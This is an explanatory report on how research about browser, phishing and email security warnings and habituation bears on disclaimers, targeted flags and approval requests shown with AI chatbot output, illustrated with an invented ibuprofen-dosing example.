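# What research on security warnings and habituation implies for warnings on AI output

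## What is a warning on AI output, and how is a warning meant to work?

A warning on AI output is a message that an AI product shows because an answer may be wrong or harmful, or because the product is about to do something its user might want to stop. The most familiar is the small print near a chatbot's answers saying that it can make mistakes. Researchers studied warnings long before chatbots existed. The computer scientist Lorrie Cranor, in *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop* (2008), traces the work back to Yale, where researchers tested colours for railway signals between 1904 and 1906. Researchers later ran experiments on medicine bottles and alcohol labels, and then on the messages in which web browsers flag fraudulent sites. Much of that research examines whether people notice a warning, understand it and do what it advises, and how far repetition weakens their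 response, an effect psychologists call habituation.

In an invented example, a parent asks a chatbot how much ibuprofen to give a feverish two-year-old and mentions having infant drops. In the United States, those drops contain twice as much drug per millilitre as the children's liquid. The chatbot answers 5 millilitres, which is a normal dose of the children's liquid but a double dose of the drops. The line about mistakes appears in grey under the answer. Real dosing errors occur even in tools for professionals. UW School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026) describes a study of OpenEvidence that lists a dangerously high drug dose among the tool's errors.

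The outcome alone doesn't show whether the warning had any effect. A parent who gives the right dose may have read the label on the box and never seen the warning, while a parent who gives a double dose may have seen it and tried to check the amount, but made a mistake.

### The warnings that AI products show

A general disclaimer is a notice that appears with every answer, whatever its content. OpenAI's *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* gives the long version, which is that ChatGPT can sound confident when it is wrong and users should check important information. Mozilla's *Disclaimer*, a January 2026 entry in the browser maker's bug tracker, requests text to the effect that "Assistant can make mistakes" and notes that no official wording exists yet. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told The Verge in August 2025, as reported by The Free Press Journal, that OpenAI would keep advising people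 to double-check until the system was "provably more reliable than a human expert across all domains". By that standard, the advice would remain even in fields where the model is already more reliable than experts.

Disclaimers can also serve a purpose even if nobody reads them. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025) treats OpenAI's wording on legal advice as part of an effort to protect the company from liability. Such wording may offer little protection. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) cites *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website.

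A model can also include a caveat in its answer, such as "I am not a doctor." EMARKETER's *Chatbots scale back their medical advice warnings* describes a study that tested models from OpenAI, Google and about a dozen other developers on 500 health questions and found that such caveats had become less common. The researchers counted only statements that the model was unqualified to give medical guidance, so they would have recorded a switch from "I am not a doctor" to "ask your doctor" as a dropped warning.

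A targeted flag marks a particular answer, or part of one, that seems more likely to be wrong or harmful. Unique's *AI Answer Assessment* describes a flag that rates an answer green, yellow or red for hallucination, meaning plausible text without a basis in the source. The rating appears in a panel beneath the finished message. Vaquill, which makes a legal research tool, labels each response verified, partially verified or unverified, and marks weakly supported claims in the text. LexisNexis (2025) places "At Risk" alerts beside individual cases in the search results of its AI research product, and does not link citations it has not verified.

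Google once offered the public a similar feature. In 2024, *View related sources & double-check responses from Gemini Apps* described a menu command that highlighted statements in green where a search found similar content, and in orange where it found different content or nothing relevant. The current page, *View related sources from Gemini Apps*, covers only links to sources. The older feature was unusual for a warning because users saw it only if they were suspicious enough to ask for it.

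Other messages concern what the user asks for or what the system does. OpenAI has at times shown ChatGPT users a notice that their message may violate its usage policies. A blocking warning stops the user until they choose to continue or go back. Social networks put these warnings over graphic photographs, and an AI product can do the same with a sensitive image or answer. An approval request asks the user to allow an action before an AI agent takes it. An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks with some independence. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code can ask before they run a command or change a file.

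| Warning | What sets it off | Can the user ignore it? | When it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| General disclaimer | Nothing: every answer has it | Yes | Beside the answer |
| Caveat in the answer | Usually the topic | Yes | With the answer |
| Targeted flag | A check on this answer or its sources | Usually | With the answer or after it |
| Notice about rules | The content of the request or reply | Usually | After the user sends the request |
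| Blocking warning | The kind of content | No | Before the content |
| Approval request | The kind of action | No | Before the action |

The third column matters a good deal in security research. A passive warning is one that people can ignore without doing anything. Cranor puts security messages on a scale, with an icon that changes colour at the passive end. Firefox's phishing warning, which kept a suspected page from loading until the user clicked to override it, is at the other end. She advised choosing a place on the scale by how severe the hazard is, how often people meet it, and how far safety depends on what they do. Frequent interruptions over small risks may lead people to ignore similar warnings about large ones.

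Cranor also distinguishes warnings, which alert people to act immediately to avoid a hazard, from notices, which describe something so that people can judge it for themselves. By her definitions, "ChatGPT can make mistakes" is closer to a notice about ChatGPT than to a warning about the ibuprofen.

### The chain from message to behaviour

The psychologist Michael Wogalter and his collaborators developed a widely used model of how warnings work, the communication-human information processing model, or C-HIP. *Research-based guidelines for warning design and evaluation* (Wogalter, Conzola and Smith-Jackson, 2002) presents it as a sequence in which a source sends a message through a channel to a receiver. The message must then pass through the receiver's attention, comprehension, attitudes and beliefs, and motivation before it affects behaviour. The version in *Preface to the Special Issue*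 (Mayhorn and Wogalter, 2010) splits attention into switching to the warning and staying with it, and adds the surroundings, such as bad lighting or other people. Processing can stop at any stage, according to *A Communication–Human Information Processing (C–HIP) approach to warning effectiveness in the workplace* (Conzola and Wogalter, 2001).

Cranor adapted the model to computer security. She added interference, since an attacker can block or forge a message, and capability, since designers sometimes ask people to do things they cannot. She intended it as a checklist for finding failures, and defined the relations between its parts loosely because people skip and repeat steps.

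Even so, a warning can seem adequate at every stage and still do little overall, because the success rates multiply. People must notice the warning, understand it, believe it, judge it worth the effort, and act on it. The parent with the ibuprofen could drop out at any of these five stages. As a made-up example, if 90% of the people who reach each stage get past it, 59% complete all five, but at 70% per stage only 17% do.

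**Noticing.** The parent is looking for a number and finds it. Wogalter and colleagues list features that make a printed warning conspicuous, including large bold type, strong contrast, colour, borders and symbols. A grey line in small type has few of these, and it appears in the same place every time. The closest equivalent in a browser is the padlock icon, and Cranor cites an eye-tracking study in which most users never tried to look for it. TechMagic's *AI patterns library*, a design agency's collection of examples, shows Microsoft Copilot's disclaimer under the text box and Claude's under the message, near the buttons for actions such as copying. The agency is confident that users will notice Claude's disclaimer as they copy. It may be right, but a parent who has read "5 mL" has no reason to copy anything.

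**Understanding.** A general disclaimer is easy to read but hard to apply. According to Wogalter and colleagues, an effective warning has four parts: a signal word such as "caution", the hazard, its consequences, and instructions for avoiding it. For the parent, that might read: "Warning: infant drops are stronger than children's liquid. A double dose could harm your child. Compare the milligrams per millilitre on your bottle." A general disclaimer can't include these details because the same text has to suit every answer, including recipes. "Check important information" leaves the parent to decide what is important and what to check it against.

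More specific signals can confuse people too. Gemini used the same orange highlight for statements that the search results seemed to contradict and for statements on which the search had found nothing. *When Should I Trust This?* (Augenstein, 2026) found, through interviews and a survey of 1,000 people, that users interpret an AI system's stated confidence in diverse and ambiguous ways.

**Believing.** The parent may doubt the warning if this chatbot has already given them a hundred good answers. Cranor describes a user who saw that a phishing warning offered an option to continue and concluded that the danger "couldn't be that bad". A parent who gets a complete dosing answer may likewise assume that the company would have blocked it if it could hurt a child. Blanchard and colleagues observe that the organisation that posts the disclaimer also markets the system, and its marketing can suppress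 the doubt that the disclaimer is meant to raise.

A warning on AI output also depends on people judging that a check is worth the effort. Cranor writes that people who mind delay more than risk will tend to ignore a security message, and checking a dose at two in the morning while a child is crying is a delay. Design can shorten that delay. Thomson Reuters' *Verify AI-generated responses* describes citations that include a snippet of the source passage, so a tax researcher can check a statement without opening the whole document. In Augenstein's study, people regarded sources as crucial but worried about how reliable they were and how much work it took to use them.

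**Acting.** Suppose the parent does look for a dosing chart, finds one for the children's liquid, and reads 5 millilitres. The chart is genuine and appears to confirm the answer. The parent has noticed, understood, believed and obeyed the disclaimer, and the child still gets twice the correct dose. This is a failure of capability, which Cranor added to the model, because the parent did not know that strength differs between bottles. OpenAI's *A family guide to help teens use AI responsibly* tells readers to open any linked source and make sure it supports the answer. The advice is sound, but following it requires some idea of what a mismatch would look like.

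### Scepticism, verification and reliance

The parent with the wrong chart had doubts, acted on them, and relied on the bad answer anyway. A study that recorded only the dose would not distinguish this parent from one who never saw the line. Blanchard and colleagues argue that research on AI advice often blurs scepticism, verification and reliance. Scepticism is recognising that an answer may be wrong or need checking. Verification is checking it against another source, which may or may not reveal the error. Asking the same chatbot whether it is sure is not verification; Google acknowledges in *Learn about responses from Gemini Apps* that Gemini can misrepresent even how it works and how it cites sources. Reliance is whether the answer affects what the person decides.

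Any of these can occur without the others. People may doubt an answer and still use it, or reject it without having found anything wrong. But of the 18 studies that Blanchard and colleagues tabulate, all examine reliance, six examine verification, two examine scepticism, and none examines all three. When people in such a study follow bad advice despite a warning, the result often doesn't show whether the warning failed to make them doubt the advice or raised doubt that they didn't act on. A more conspicuous warning might help in the first case, whereas in the second people need an easier way to check.

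A warning can also reduce reliance too much. Overreliance means following AI advice when it is wrong, while appropriate reliance means following it when it is right and not following it when it is wrong. If ten answers in a hundred are wrong, a warning that made people reject all hundred would eliminate overreliance, but people would also lose ninety correct answers. An experiment that includes only wrong answers cannot distinguish that warning from a useful one.

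Doubt can also arise without any warning. Blanchard and colleagues distinguish scepticism that comes from something in the answer, such as an inconsistency, from scepticism about a whole category of content, such as medical guidance or citations. In June 2026, they knew of no study that had varied the category. Augenstein's experiment, which appeared that October, used gardening, mathematical and medical questions with 5,151 participants. They were sceptical of medical answers whichever indicator of confidence or sources accompanied them. The experiment did not concern disclaimers, but it suggests that the parent in our example may have been wary before reading the disclaimer, which would then have added little doubt. In the survey and interviews, wary people checked answers selectively.

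### How an AI warning differs from a browser warning

A browser shows a phishing warning when something about a particular site looks suspicious, such as an address that matches a list of reported frauds. The detector may be mistaken, but its warning is still evidence about that site. A general disclaimer on AI output appears under every answer, right or wrong, so it provides no evidence about any particular one. If one answer in ten is wrong, about the rate that The Free Press Journal gave for GPT-5, the chance that a given answer is wrong is still one in ten after the user has read the disclaimer. Newcomers can learn from it that chatbots make mistakes, but only a warning shown only on suspect answers can help users decide which ones to check.

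Blocking browser warnings and AI warnings also appear at different times. Wogalter and colleagues report that warnings work best close to the hazard in time and space; in one experiment, 98% of participants noticed a warning on the file cabinet they were using. A blocking browser warning appears before the page does. An AI warning often sits beside text that the user has already read, and Unique's rating appears only once the message is complete. Internet Explorer once had a passive phishing warning with a similar weakness. It usually appeared a few seconds after the page and vanished if the user typed anything, so people could dismiss it before they saw it. Cranor recommended replacing it with an active warning.

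The gap is even wider with the ibuprofen, because the harm happens in the kitchen some minutes later. Cranor notes that when a security warning appears whenever the system detects a hazard, people don't have to work out when it applies. With a general disclaimer, they have to remember the warning and recognise for themselves when it applies.

Obeying a browser warning is also easy, since the user only has to close the window. In the user study that Cranor discusses, everyone who understood the phishing warnings and decided to heed them managed to do so. Some people mistook the warning for a temporary fault and kept clicking the link in the fraudulent email, but they never reached the site because the warning blocked it. A disclaimer on AI output doesn't offer this protection, because a person who misses or misunderstands it already has the answer and can use it.

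Among AI warnings, the approval request is most like the browser's blocking page, because it interrupts before anything has happened and is easy to refuse. But it may not be based on evidence of danger, as the browser's page is, because an agent that asks before every command also asks about harmless ones.

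## Do people heed browser and phishing warnings, and which designs do better?

In 2013, two researchers counted how people responded to browsers' blocking pages on their own computers, and found that most people turned back at most kinds of warning. This was better than many security researchers had expected. For most of the 2000s, they had assumed that users would ignore browser warnings. Felten and McGraw wrote, in a much-repeated line, that anyone offered a choice between dancing pigs and security would pick the pigs every time, and laboratory studies seemed to confirm that users put security second.

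Researchers often use two measures. Adherence is the share of warnings after which people do what the warning advises. The click-through rate is the share of blocking warnings that people dismiss to continue, so an adherence of 70% means a click-through rate of 30%.

### The laboratory studies

Egelman, Cranor and Hong (2008), in *You've Been Warned*, describe the experiment from which Cranor took several of her examples of failed warnings. They recruited 60 people in Pittsburgh for what looked like a study of online shopping. Participants used their own credit cards to buy paper clips from Amazon and cheap electronics from eBay, and checked their own email after each purchase. Each time, they also found a fake email from the researchers that threatened to cancel the order unless they followed a link to an imitation login page. The researchers had set the browsers to treat that page as a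 known fraud. At least one of the fake emails fooled 97% of participants.

Egelman and colleagues found that people heeded phishing warnings that blocked the page far more often than a passive warning. Among people who saw a blocking warning, 79% heeded it. Only one of the ten people given Internet Explorer's passive warning, a small box with no choices and no recommendation, did so. The other nine gave their details to the fake site, the same number as in a group of ten who saw no warning. Results also varied between the blocking warnings. None of the 20 people using Firefox 2 gave away their details, compared with nine of the 20 who got Internet Explorer 7's blocking warning.

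Only the passive design looked ineffective. The difference between the two blocking warnings is harder to interpret. Familiarity may have weakened the Internet Explorer warning, since half of that group recognised it, compared with four of the 20 Firefox users, and Internet Explorer used a similar page for a much less serious problem. One participant explained, "Oh, I always ignore those." But people took part with the browser they already used, so the groups may have differed in other ways, and the Firefox group was small. Even if one Firefox user in seven would normally proceed despite the warning, a group of 20 would include no such person about one time in twenty.

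That less serious problem was a faulty certificate. When a browser opens a secure connection, it checks a digital certificate to confirm the site's identity. If the check fails, somebody may be intercepting the connection, but more often the site's owner has let the certificate expire or set it up wrongly. The browser usually can't tell which, so it shows a certificate warning, also called an SSL warning after the protocol, and lets the user decide whether to continue.

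In *Crying Wolf* (2009), Sunshine, Egelman and colleagues showed certificate warnings to 100 people as they looked up information on websites, including their own bank's. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) summarises the results. On the bank's site, 90% of participants clicked through the warning in Firefox 2, 55% in Firefox 3 and 90% in Internet Explorer 7. On a university library's site, where much less was at stake, the rates were only 5 to 10 percentage points higher, at 95%, 60% and 100%.

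The same team had also surveyed 409 people, and fewer than half said they would continue past such a warning. The survey answers were more cautious than the laboratory participants' behavior. In an earlier experiment by Dhamija and colleagues, 15 of 22 people clicked quickly through a certificate warning without reading it, and only one could later recall its contents.

### Twenty-five million warnings

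Akhawe and Felt collected data through Firefox and Chrome, which can send usage statistics to their makers if the user agrees. They added counters for three kinds of blocking warning: phishing warnings, certificate warnings, and malware warnings, which appear before sites known to spread harmful software. In the spring and early summer of 2013, they recorded 25,405,944 impressions, where each impression is one showing of a warning.

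| Warning | Click-through rate, Firefox | Click-through rate, Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Most people obeyed each of the six warnings except Chrome's certificate warning, which was also by far the most common, with 16.7 million impressions. Firefox's 33% clickthrough rate for certificate warnings is based on only 10,976 impressions, all from people using pre-release versions of the browser. They may be more technically skilled than average, and they clicked through more often in several comparisons, so the rate for ordinary Firefox users may have been lower.

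Technical skill didn't reliably make people more careful. Linux users, who probably have more of it on average, clicked through 34.8% of Firefox's phishing warnings, against 8.9% for Windows users. Linux gives no extra protection against typing a password into a fake bank site, though its users have good reason to worry less about malware, since little of it targets Linux.

Some of the data also suggest that people were making decisions rather than dismissing the warning automatically. Chrome's certificate warning named the specific fault, and click-through ranged from 57.4% for an expired certificate to 81.8% for one from an issuer not on the computer's trusted list. The type of fault made much less difference in Firefox, whose main warning didn't name it. Firefox also offered to remember the user's decision permanently, with the box ticked in advance. Users who reached that box unticked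 it in 21.3% of cases, going ahead but apparently with some doubt.

Many users decided quickly. Of the people who clicked through Chrome's certificate warning, 47% did so within 1.5 seconds, and the same share of those who left did so within 3.5 seconds. Users clicked "Help me understand" on only 1.6% of Chrome's certificate warnings.

### Why laboratory and field disagree

People heed most phishing warnings that block the page. Egelman and colleagues found 79% adherence to such warnings in 2008. Five years later, with different designs, adherence in the field was 82% in Chrome and 91% in Firefox. Much of the pessimism about warnings came from studies of toolbars, padlocks and other passive signals, which browser makers had by then demoted or replaced, in some cases because of those studies.

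Findings conflict on certificate warnings. Sunshine and colleagues found that 55% to 60% of people clicked through Firefox 3's warning, and a later replication by Sotirakopoulos and colleagues found 80% for a nearly identical version. Akhawe and Felt found 33% for its successor, which had the same layout but different wording. The new wording may have helped, but the laboratory setting probably mattered more, since 46% of participants in the replication said they had clicked through because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task.

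In an experiment by Schechter and colleagues, 53% of the 57 participants clicked through a certificate warning on a bank's website. Among those who logged in with their own details instead of playing a role with invented ones, 36% did.

Field figures can also be distorted, because they count warnings rather than people. Akhawe and Felt give the example of a user who meets two sites that trigger warnings, leaves one for good and visits the other nine times. Firefox saves the exception after the first visit, so the user ignores one of two warnings, a click-through rate of 50%. Chrome at that time repeated the warning on every visit, so the same user would ignore nine of ten, a rate of 90%.

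Chrome also refused to let users past certificate errors on some important sites, such as Google and PayPal. The researchers left these warnings out of the click-through rate because nobody could click through them. Such warnings made up 20% of Chrome's total and 1% of Firefox's. If people would have been more careful on those sites than on others, leaving them out makes Chrome's users look less careful than they were. Akhawe and Felt estimate that this could explain up to 15 points of the 37-point gap between the two browsers' click-through rates.

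If an experiment on AI warnings pays people to finish a task with a chatbot, they have the same reason as Sunshine's participants to continue despite a warning. A company's usage records avoid that problem, but they don't show whether people who heeded a warning were right to do so.

### Chrome tries to close the gap

Felt and her colleagues at Google then tried to find out what Firefox was doing better. In August 2013, they randomly assigned a small share of Chrome users to the standard certificate warning or one of six alternatives, and recorded 130,754 impressions in ten days (Felt, Almuhimedi and colleagues, 2014, *Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome's SSL Warning*).

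Three of the alternatives added a picture to Chrome's warning. According to earlier psychological research, people behave more cooperatively near images of watching eyes, so one version showed a policeman staring at the user and another showed a criminal doing the same. The third showed a red traffic light, as a comparison without a face. The remaining alternatives copied Firefox's warning: one almost exactly, one without its small human figure, and one in Google's house style.

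The pictures had little effect. The click-through rate was 67.9% with the standard warning, 68.9% with the policeman, 68.8% with the traffic light and 66.5% with the criminal. The rate was about 56% for all three copies of the Firefox warning, so neither the human figure nor the house style mattered. Since everyone in the test was using Chrome, the 12-point reduction must come from the design rather than from the sort of person who chooses Firefox. The real Firefox warning ended with an additional confirmation box, at which 15% of users turned back, and the researchers estimated that adding one might have lowered Chrome's rate by another 8 points. On that estimate, design explains between a third and a half of the gap between the browsers.

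The test also cast doubt on the common practice of requiring extra clicks to get past a warning. The copies of the Firefox warning required two clicks, and 98% of the people who made the first also made the second. Akhawe and Felt had already suspected that extra clicks deter few people. People seem to decide once, so another click only bothers those who have already decided. Firefox's own confirmation box did better, perhaps because it showed people technical details and was more complicated to get through.

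### The redesign

In *Improving SSL Warnings*, Felt, Ainslie and colleagues (2015) redesigned Chrome's warning from scratch, using the research literature, and removed the technical language. The old warning began with a statement that the site's security certificate was not trusted, and it mentioned an issuing entity and the computer's operating system. The new one began with "Your connection is not private", followed by an explanation that attackers might be trying to steal passwords, messages or credit card details. By a standard readability formula, the text dropped from a US 11th-grade reading level to between sixth and seventh grade.

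They also adopted what they called opinionated design, a layout that pushes people towards the safe choice. In the old warning, the buttons for leaving and continuing were equally prominent. The new one had a bright blue button that led back to safety and a plain grey link for continuing, which appeared only after the user clicked "Advanced".

In the summer of 2014, the team tested the two changes on users of pre-release versions of Chrome, with more than 4,000 impressions for each version of the warning. Adherence was 30.9% with the old warning. The new text in the old layout raised it only to 32.1%, but the new text and new layout together raised it to 58.3%. A version with a yellow background, which the researchers had expected to do best, reached 53.3%.

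Google released the grey version to all Chrome users that August. Adherence rose from 37% in the last month of the old warning to 62%, and was still 61% around the turn of the year, measured over 26.5 million impressions. Novelty is therefore unlikely to explain the improvement, although most people saw at most one certificate warning a month and so had few chances to get used to it.

The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the attractive blue button from that of the hidden grey link. Earlier studies found that hurdles like the hidden link raised adherence by 2% to 15%, depending on how complicated they were. If hiding the link had an effect in that range here, making the safe choice prominent would account for much of the remaining increase, but nobody tested a version with the blue button and a visible link.

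### Obeying without understanding

The researchers' main goal was to make people understand the warning, and they did not achieve it. They showed 7,537 people who were trying to read articles online a picture of a warning in a neutral layout and asked each person one question about it. One question was whether ignoring the error while checking email might let malware onto your computer or let a hacker read your email. The second answer is correct. With Chrome's old text 37.7% chose it, and with the new text 49.2% did, which is about what guessing would produce. The old text and the other browsers' texts did worse than guessing.

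Respondents also answered a question about what a hacker might see if the user ignored the warning on Bank of America's website. Only 18% correctly picked bank statements, whether they saw the old text or the new. Most chose "all of the above", which included films they had watched and documents on their own computer. They did somewhat better at judging how likely an attack was. As a group, they rated an attack more likely on a banking site than on a film site, which is right, because banks seldom let their certificates lapse.

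Adherence nearly doubled in the experiment while understanding stayed poor. Poor understanding may not matter much for a phishing warning. Akhawe and Felt describe the false alarm rate of the list behind these warnings as negligible, so nearly everyone who sees one should leave, and those who do are equally safe from the site whatever their reason.

People who heed a warning may still fall for the next attack. In the shopping experiment, 32% of those who heeded the warning still believed the fake email and thought that their order would now be cancelled. When the researchers asked 25 participants where the links had come from, only three realised that the sender had nothing to do with Amazon or eBay.

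Certificate warnings are a harder case, because many are false alarms. Browser statistics don't record which ones, so we can't tell from Chrome's 62% adherence rate how many attacks its warning stopped. A user who understands the warning can risk visiting an obscure hobby site but not the bank's, whereas a user who just follows the blue button treats both alike. For this reason, Felt, Ainslie and colleagues regard adherence as a fallback goal for when comprehension can't be achieved.

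This limits how far the redesign can serve as a model for AI products. Google could make one button blue because it knew which choice was safe. Since most chatbot answers are right, the safe choice is usually to check an answer rather than discard it, and a person can't check it well without understanding what might be wrong. The nearest equivalent would be a prominent button that opened the source, but the person would still have to check the answer against it.

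### Warnings in email

A browser warning appears after someone has clicked on a link and has already half decided to trust it. Email programs can show a warning earlier, as Gmail does with a banner at the top of a suspicious message. But banners tend to be vague, so the reader has to work out which part of the email is dangerous.

Petelka, Zou and Schaub (2019), in *Put Your Warning Where Your Link Is*, tested whether a phishing warning should sit beside the link. They paid 701 people, recruited online, to go through an inbox of ten emails and report whether the links worked. Three of the emails contained a phishing link and seemed to come from Chase, Venmo or Yahoo. Each group saw either no warning, a banner, a full browser page after clicking, or a small box beside the link that showed the true web address. The box was either visible from the start or appeared when the reader hovered over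 the link. For half of the people who got the box, the researchers also disabled the original link, so they could reach the site only by clicking the true address in the box.

| Warning | Click-through rate on phishing links |
|---|---|
| None | 76.7% |
| Banner at the top of the email | 44.0% |
| Box at the link, always visible | 33.7% |
| Box at the link, on hovering | 30.4% |
| Box always visible, original link disabled | 15.6% |
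| Browser page after the click | 11.8% |
| Box on hovering, original link disabled | 8.7% |

Moving the warning to the link helped, and disabling the link helped more. Whether the warning box was there from the start or popped up made no significant difference. People who got the banner hovered over the phishing links longer than people who got the box, as if looking for the problem. They seem to have taken the warning seriously, but many of them still clicked.

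The high rates throughout reflect the task, since the quickest way to find out whether a link works is to click on it. The task also makes the browser page look more effective, because participants who saw a full-screen warning had their answer about the link and no reason to go further. In the 2019 results, the best link warning was statistically indistinguishable from the browser page, and the four link warnings taken together did worse. These results don't support the ranking on Petelka's later project page, *Anti-Phishing Warnings in Email Inboxes*, which places warnings at the link above full browser pages.

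*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) reports a much larger trial of warnings, run on employees during their normal work. Over 15 months, a company with more than 56,000 employees in logistics, finance, transport and IT sent eight simulated phishing emails to each of 14,733 employees. They knew that the company sometimes ran such exercises but not that they were in a study. A third of the employees, chosen at random, got no warning on these emails. Another third got a short notice above the message saying that it looked suspicious, in the style of Outlook's usual warnings. The rest got a longer notice that listed the reasons, such as a mismatch between the displayed link and its real destination.

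Employees without warnings clicked 3,964 times, or on about one email in ten. Those with the short warning clicked 1,427 times, and those with the detailed one 1,289 times. More serious mistakes, such as entering a password or enabling macros in an attachment, fell from 2,994 without warnings to 998 with the short warning and 893 with the detailed one. The warnings helped mostly by preventing clicks. Among employees who did click, about 70% of those with a warning went on to make a serious mistake, compared with 76% of those without one.

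These notices were passive, sitting above the email where anyone could ignore them. Yet they prevented nearly two thirds of the clicks, while Internet Explorer's passive warning had no measurable effect. This is likely in part because Internet Explorer's box appeared late and was easy to dismiss without seeing it, whereas the email notices were there before the employee had done anything. The email notices also appeared on particular messages that a company might plausibly have found suspicious, in a setting where people expect some phishing. A warning on AI output might therefore work without blocking anything if it appears before people use the answer and singles out the answers that need attention, which a general disclaimer doesn't do.

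Every email that got a warning in this trial was a simulated attack, so the results don't show how employees would have reacted to warnings that were often wrong. Later sections discuss false warnings.

The same trial tested a popular alternative to warnings, teaching people after they make a mistake. Half of the workforce was sent to an optional training page, with tips, a video and a quiz, if they fell for a phishing email. Over the whole trial, that half clicked more often than the other half, 3,593 times against 3,087. Lain and colleagues suggest that the page may have given people a false sense that the company's IT department was looking after them.

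### Does more explanation help?

The detailed notice in the company trial produced about 10% fewer clicks than the short one, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Click rates were already down to about 3.6%, so there may have been little room for improvement. But the result is consistent with Chrome's redesign, in which better text barely affected adherence, and with the finding that only 1.6% of users asked for an explanation.

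Specific information can change behaviour when it appears where people are already looking. Chrome users responded differently to different certificate faults when the main warning named the fault. Petelka and colleagues designed a warning box that showed the address the link really led to.

Language models have made it much easier to write such explanations for each case. *How Can We Effectively Use LLMs for Phishing Detection* (2025) tested commercial and open-source models on 19,131 real phishing websites, and the best of them, one of OpenAI's GPT models, detected 93.86%. Older deep learning systems rarely raised a false alarm about a legitimate site but missed at least 64% of the phishing ones. The language models' explanations may also help an analyst who has to review a decision. For ordinary readers, though, they resemble the detailed notice in the company trial, so there is little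 reason to expect them to prevent many more clicks than a short warning does. The better detection rate seems more useful, because readers get no warning about a site the system misses.

Other recent work tries to make people think without giving them more to read. *URL Inspection Tasks* (2025) describes three small exercises for users to complete before following a link in an email: picking the intended address from a list, highlighting the part of the link that identifies the site, or typing the name of the site they mean to visit. A warning appears only if the user gets the exercise wrong, as someone who has mistaken a fake address for the real one would. This is a clever way to direct warnings to the people a link has fooled, but everyone else has to do the exercise too. The researchers tested the exercises on 2,673 people who played employees of an invented company.

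*Restricting the Link* (Petelka, Berens and colleagues, 2025) compares disabling the link with a milder restriction, a short delay before the link becomes clickable. Both are meant to draw attention to the warning and give people a reason to look at the address. According to Petelka's project page, a delay can also make a warning more effective.

### What the better designs cost the user

Interrupting people is the most reliable way to get them to notice a warning, and each interruption takes little time. Half of Chrome's certificate warnings took people no more than about two seconds. Interrupting people who are in no danger does more harm, because it wastes their time and teaches them that the warning can be wrong. The Internet Explorer users who ignored a serious phishing warning had learned this from a similar-looking page about certificates. Egelman and colleagues recommended keeping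 blocking warnings for clear dangers and making serious warnings look different from minor ones. They also mentioned warnings that change their appearance as a possible remedy.

A warning at the point of decision, such as a box beside a link, requires less effort from the reader than a banner does, but the detector has to pick the right link. A banner can express a general suspicion, whereas a wrong guess about a link may disable something the reader needs. Warnings beside links can also be intrusive. When Pham and colleagues interviewed 18 people about different designs for *How Johnny Experiences Phishing Warnings*, obtrusiveness came up in connection with several features, and people were sometimes unsure where a warning had come from. That uncertainty is a problem in email because an attacker controls everything inside the message and could add a reassuring box of their own.

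A clear safe option can make it harder for users to disagree with a warning, and the more a design hides the alternative, the harder this is to see in the results. After Chrome's redesign, Felt, Ainslie and colleagues checked the browser's help pages for complaints from people who couldn't find the way through. They found none, but they couldn't count people who gave up in frustration or opened the site in another browser, all of whom would count as successes in Chrome's statistics. Some participants in Sunshine's study had asked to switch browsers when they couldn't get past Firefox's warning.

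## How quickly do people stop noticing a repeated warning, and what slows this?

Attention to a warning starts to fall the second time people see it. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, 2015), brain scans showed that activity in the visual areas dropped sharply when a security warning was shown a second time and kept declining after that. Behaviour changes more slowly. In a three-week field experiment, students at first turned down 87% of the apps that asked for dangerous permissions. By the end they turned down 55% if the warning always looked the same, and 76% if its appearance kept changing.

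### What habituation is

Research on security warnings mostly relies on a theory that Groves and Thompson proposed in 1970. When people first encounter a stimulus, their brain forms a model of it. When the stimulus appears again, the brain automatically and unconsciously compares it with the model, and responds less if the two match. If the stimulus has changed, the response returns. If the stimulus is absent for a while, the model fades, and the response partly recovers the next time it appears.

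Biologists have found habituation in every organism they have studied, down to single-celled protozoa. It saves effort for things that matter. Neuroscientists disagree about whether neurons respond less because they need time to recover or because the brain responds less to what it expects. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues think both probably contribute (*Tuning Out Security Warnings*, 2018). If expectation matters, a disclaimer that appears in the same place under every AI answer is easy to tune out because it is predictable.

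Fatigue, habit and a deliberate choice to ignore warnings can all look like habituation. A tired person responds less to everything, including things they have never seen, so researchers insert new images among the repeated ones to check for fatigue. A habit is a learned action that a cue sets off, such as clicking "OK" whenever a box appears. In the C-HIP model, habituation weakens attention, one of the early stages in processing a warning, whereas habit affects behaviour, the final stage. Some people also notice a warning but decide to ignore it, perhaps because many earlier warnings were false.

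Researchers can seldom distinguish these explanations using click-through rates alone. Akhawe and Felt found that users clicked through Chrome's most common certificate error more often and faster than any other, and suspected warning fatigue. But users may also have learned that this error was usually harmless. A low click-through rate doesn't prove that people are paying attention either, since they can stop looking closely at a warning and still obey it because they recognise it.

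### Five days in a brain scanner

Vance and colleagues tried to observe habituation directly. They scanned the brain of each of 15 young adults at the same time of day on five consecutive days. Each day, the participants saw 160 pictures of security warnings and 100 of ordinary software, for three seconds each, and rated how severe the content was. An eye tracker counted their fixations, the moments when the eyes rest on one spot.

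The pictures showed 40 different warnings, each four times a day. Half of the warnings never changed. The other half were polymorphic, meaning that their appearance changed each time. Each day they appeared once with a warning symbol, once with a red background, once jiggling and once growing. These four variations had held attention best among twelve that the same research group had tested earlier. *From Warning to Wallpaper* (Anderson, Vance and colleagues, 2016) describes that earlier test, on 25 people in a scanner, and a second one, which inferred attention from the mouse movements of 80 people at their own computers. In both tests, people habituated less to the changing warnings than to conventional ones.

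Over the five days, the average number of fixations on a warning fell 19%, from 9.1 to 7.35. More than half of that drop came between the first day and the second. Within a day, each repetition reduced the number by about a quarter of a fixation, so it fell by about 0.76 over the four showings. Overnight, participants regained 0.37 on average, or roughly half of what they had lost that day. The scans also showed recovery on the second, third and fourth days, but no significant recovery on the fifth.

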